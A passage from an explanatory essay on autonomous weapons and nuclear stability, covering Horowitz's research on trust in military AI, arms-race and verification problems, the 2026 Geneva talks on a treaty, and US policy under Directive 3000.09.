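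People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. In their June 2023 preprint, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

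Participants who had got every aircraft wrong in the practice rounds changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from AI, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right.

But changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes correct. The curve shows who relied on AI most, but not necessarily who relied on it too much. Some evidence on over-reliance comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Horowitz and Kahn counted the changes these participants made that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

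This is useful evidence that training could help, but the participants were members of the public rather than a missile crew, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The high end of the curve also rests on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index whose top scores were close to 0.9. Earlier laboratory work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites in his 2026 article, measured errors more directly. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

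### How trust in military AI may change

Horowitz's 2026 article extends the question from individuals to armed forces. He describes three stages in the life of a new technology. In the first, people expect more from it than it can deliver. An armed force that fields AI at this stage is prone to automation bias. It may trust an unproven warning system, or take chances in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance.

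Accidents and disappointments then reduce trust while the technology keeps improving. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading ones were mature, and their army probably fought less well as a result. A nuclear-armed government in the trust gap might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. In the last stage, calibration, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

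Pessimists expect governments to delegate too much to machines, while optimists expect military caution to prevent it. Based on the model, Horowitz thinks each side could be right at a different time. He also notes that a little distrust of the machines may be useful where a false alarm could start a war, and that an early accident could set adoption back.

The last stage is the least certain. The Patriot had been in service for about two decades when its crews shot down the two aircraft, so long use was not enough for them to learn when to doubt it. Software also changes, and experience with one version may mislead people about the next. Calibrating trust will be particularly difficult for nuclear warning, because operators may see false alarms but have no real attacks to learn from. In their 2023 preprint, Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in a mature technology to settle into a more stable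 form of overconfidence. Their experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that an army will move from one stage to the next.

Governments also differ in how much risk they have reason to accept, so Horowitz predicts that nuclear powers confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, while one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept the unreliability.

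American and Russian attitudes only partly fit the prediction. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, an underwater drone that Putin discussed in 2018. But Horowitz explains Russia's interest by its weak conventional forces, which is a different reason from doubting that it could retaliate. This weakness might make Russia rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

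A government's confidence in its second strike may depend on its rival's AI. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. Even if a disarming strike remained impractical, the government might lose confidence and turn to automation. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own officers may want fewer people involved in carrying out a launch order, however secure their missiles are.

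*Delegating Destruction* describes another motive for automation that a secure arsenal would not remove. In the Estonia scenario, Russia automates its threat so that it can keep territory it has seized, not because it fears a disarming strike. Horowitz answers in the other 2026 article that leaders dislike limiting their own options. That is probably true most of the time, but leaders who have already risked an invasion may be an exception.

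With evidence on AI and nuclear stability still scarce, Horowitz's later work mainly adds conditions to the 2019 argument. The three-stage model implies that uncertainty about autonomous weapons will restrain governments least when the weapons are new and leaders are overconfident. The MPs' answers also suggest that if doubt about an enemy's machine makes a government back down, uncertainty may prevent a war by rewarding the country that made the threat.

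The argument about speed has changed much less. Neither survey presented people with the prospect of a rapid defeat, and RAND's single game could not isolate the effect of machine speed. Horowitz still warns that conventional uses of AI could threaten strategic stability even if governments made its nuclear uses as safe as possible. Better calibration would not remove this danger, because a rival with exposed airfields has even more reason to fear waiting if a fast weapon works exactly as its makers promised.

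## Arms races, arms control and the article's place in policy

Doubts about autonomous weapons may make a government hesitate to attack, but in peacetime they can make it more willing to build such weapons. According to Grauer, Horowitz stressed in his 2019 article that governments were unsure both how the weapons would perform and how far their rivals had got in developing them. Rivals' progress is hard to judge because the research is dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. For example, a company that teaches delivery drones to recognise a landing site is also solving part of the problem of recognising a parked aircraft. Foreign spies could watch its test flights and read its engineers' papers without learning whether an air force had adopted the software.

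Officers are uneasy about deploying systems they can't fully trust. Horowitz thought an arms race could follow if fear of what other countries were doing outweighed this unease.

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of doubt can have opposite effects. Suppose a government can put a new drone into service now or test it for two more years. Hurrying brings an expected loss of 20, in arbitrary units, from accidents and failures. Waiting brings no loss if its rival also waits, but a loss of 50 if the rival goes ahead. Hurrying is better on average once the chance that the rival will go ahead exceeds 20/50, or 40%. Doubt about its own drone is a reason to wait, because if the expected loss from accidents doubles to 40, the threshold rises to 80%. Doubt about the rival can be a reason to hurry. A government that knew its rival was years behind would keep testing, while one that had no idea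 might guess 50% and hurry. The rival would then see the new drones and raise its own estimate.

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own programme. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a few. Photographs would reveal far less about a rival's targeting software than about its missiles.

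Horowitz did not expect an arms race soon. According to Grauer, he concluded that progress towards autonomous weapons was unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term, though the longer term was less clear. Grauer wanted to know in which political settings officers' doubts about a weapon would prevail over politicians' fears of a rival.

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre called concerns about an "AI arms race" overblown. They wrote that military spending on AI was still fairly modest and that armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks. They were more worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country cuts testing short because it expects others to do the same. This could happen even without large budgets. The pressure to cut testing short is greatest just before and during a war. During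 the Second World War, for example, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

Germany mainly lost money and time. An immature autonomous weapon could do more harm in peacetime, especially on a disputed border. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of soldiers whose orders amount to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Soldiers can work out what their leaders would want in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas software follows its rules even when they no longer make sense.

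### Why software is hard to limit by treaty

Rivals could try to avoid such a race by agreeing on limits. Horowitz argued in 2019 that uncertainty makes this harder too, because governments would be writing binding rules about a technology they don't yet fully understand. Horowitz and Scharre add that diplomats of the late 19th century often foresaw which weapons would be dangerous but wrote rules that didn't fit the forms those weapons later took. In 1899, for instance, several powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders in its trenches and let the wind carry it.

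Even a well-drafted limit is of little use if neither side can tell whether the other is complying. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Either country would have needed a factory to replace its missiles, and the other might have noticed it.

Counting weapons can't distinguish between two identical drones when only one needs a person's approval before it fires. To find out which one was legal, an inspector would have to read their software, confirm that the drones were running it, and trust the owner not to load another version the next day. Few governments would allow even the first step, since the code could show an enemy how to evade or deceive the drones.

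Verification is less difficult for some dual-use research. In the same special issue, Tristan Volpe examined 3D printing, which is also mainly a civilian technology but could help a country make nuclear weapons. A country could show its peaceful intentions by accepting intrusive monitoring or buying critical parts abroad. Grauer explains that this is more feasible than with AI because the process of making nuclear weapons is well known, so inspectors would know what to look for.

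The difficulty with software is greatest for rules about how a weapon makes decisions. Governments could instead limit what outsiders can see, such as how many drones a country keeps near a border. Radar could often show that a swarm had entered a forbidden zone, whatever code it was running. Such a rule would make an accidental battle between two swarms less likely, though it would not keep a person in charge of each shot.

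### Confidence-building or binding law

Horowitz has mostly recommended confidence-building measures, such as notification, dialogue or a code of conduct. These lower the risk of unintended war without necessarily limiting weapons. They are usually less formal than arms control, and they rely on enemies' shared interest in avoiding a war that neither has chosen.

In his 2026 article, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships often operated close together, and a captain could mistake a manoeuvre for the start of an attack. The 1972 agreement set up procedures for notification and information sharing, which Horowitz thinks mildly reduced the danger. Under his proposed agreement, countries would tell each other about AI-enabled systems they had deployed in the field.

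If a software fault made an uncrewed patrol boat fire on a foreign ship, the government that owned the boat would want to explain quickly, but it couldn't easily prove that the firing was an accident. Its explanation might be more believable if it had already told the other navy that the boat was on patrol and the two sides had an established channel for discussing incidents.

Horowitz acknowledges that the agreement would work best in peacetime and that some doubt would always remain about how autonomous a weapon was. Governments might also refuse to share information that exposed their capabilities or helped a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective. He suggests that the easiest measures to agree on would make weapons safer without making them better at fighting, as coded locks did for nuclear weapons, but he admits it is unclear how this would work technically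 for AI.

He also proposes a pledge to keep people in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024. But the countries most afraid of losing their leaders and missiles in a sudden attack would have the most reason not to sign.

Many governments want binding rules instead. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva for a week. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, as did the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland,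 Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to negotiate a treaty within one year.

Supporters of a treaty argue that armed forces are already using these weapons and that every delay puts civilians at risk. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, had urged governments to act well before Horowitz's article appeared, for example in their blog post *Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer, 2016). Voluntary measures may help two navies discuss an accident, but they leave each country free to field whatever it fears the other is building.

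A binding rule can also have some effect without reliable verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Yet no government today openly claims a right to such weapons, and the treaty gives officials and scientists a legal reason to refuse to work on them. This would probably not be enough for autonomous weapons, because armed forces value them far more than they valued biological ones. A ban on clearly defined uses, such as sending machines to hunt people, would probably have a better chance than a limit on autonomy in general.

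The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the demand for binding rules. On 21 November, all 128 parties agreed to spend the next two years working out an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the parties settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoeni, expects the work to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation.

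Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block an agreement. Some observers therefore want states to consider moving the talks elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Those campaigns produced strong treaties, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain the countries that signed it and stigmatise the weapons for others. But it would do little to reassure the United States and Russia about each other, so much of the pressure Horowitz described would remain.

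### Horowitz's part in policy

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was by then about ten years old. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* quoted Horowitz as saying that it needed updating because it predated the Pentagon's joint centre for AI and its ethical principles for using AI. He also confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review that the directive required for autonomous weapons. This might reflect the military caution he has often described, although the directive's exemptions for defensive systems could also explain it.

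The Pentagon issued the revised directive in January 2023. It cited advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It also said that the core of the policy was unchanged. The Department of Defense lists the directive's originator as the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which included Horowitz's team. He was therefore close to the revision and had publicly explained the need for it, but this does not show which changes, if any, were his.

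His connection with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy is less clear. The State Department published it in February 2023, while Horowitz was at the Pentagon, and sixty countries have endorsed it. It sets out shared norms for responsible behaviour, the kind of measure he and Scharre recommended in 2021. In his 2026 article he cites it as an existing confidence-building measure without claiming any part in it. It is uncertain how firmly Washington still supports the declaration, since President Trump has reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements for military AI.

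The influence of "When speed kills" is easiest to see in scholarship. Sechser and his co-editors reprinted it, Grauer assessed it, and Horowitz cited it in his 2026 article and in his paper with Schwartz. His own citations show that he continued to develop the argument, but not that other scholars adopted it.

The article also shares ideas with government policy, but some of the policy came first. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 directive, which Scharre's team drafted, was meant to limit unintended attacks. Ideas were evidently moving between officials and scholars well before 2019, so a resemblance between the article and a later document is weak evidence that the article influenced it. There is no evidence that the article changed a government decision.

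### The pressure for speed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

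Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology. But other countries also learn from a published policy how American weapons are supposed to work, and they are less reassured by it if it may change every year.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a hurried rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that allies might then withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. An adversary might even cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This is the race to the bottom on safety that Horowitz and Scharre feared, with the added danger that a rival could exploit it.

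Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new directive had changed what the Pentagon does. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would in future. Secrecy may protect useful technology, but it also leaves rivals guessing how cautious the United States is.

Congress may put some of the safeguards into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. People would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and stop them, and the weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI for any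 decision to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the military to use autonomy as much as possible elsewhere.

A record of near misses, if the Pentagon released it, could provide some of the evidence that scholars lacked in 2019. But the same draft relies on an independent testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

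Horowitz is wary of the Senate text. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, he and Kahn called it "micro-level regulation" and said that misunderstandings about AI and weapons were already affecting decisions in Washington. Their objection to detail is fair, because detailed rules date quickly when the technology is changing. But requirements to supervise a weapon and to be able to stop it do not depend on any particular kind of software.

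The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems.

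This plan fits poorly with the 2021 judgment that armed forces were adopting AI in a routine way. Yet one country's plans do not make an arms race, and many uncrewed systems still have a human operator who chooses each target. The plan is also relevant to Grauer's question about officers and politicians. In the United States this year, much of the pressure for speed has come from the president and his defense secretary, who can overrule a cautious general.

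The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, and the Senate committee has proposed a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.
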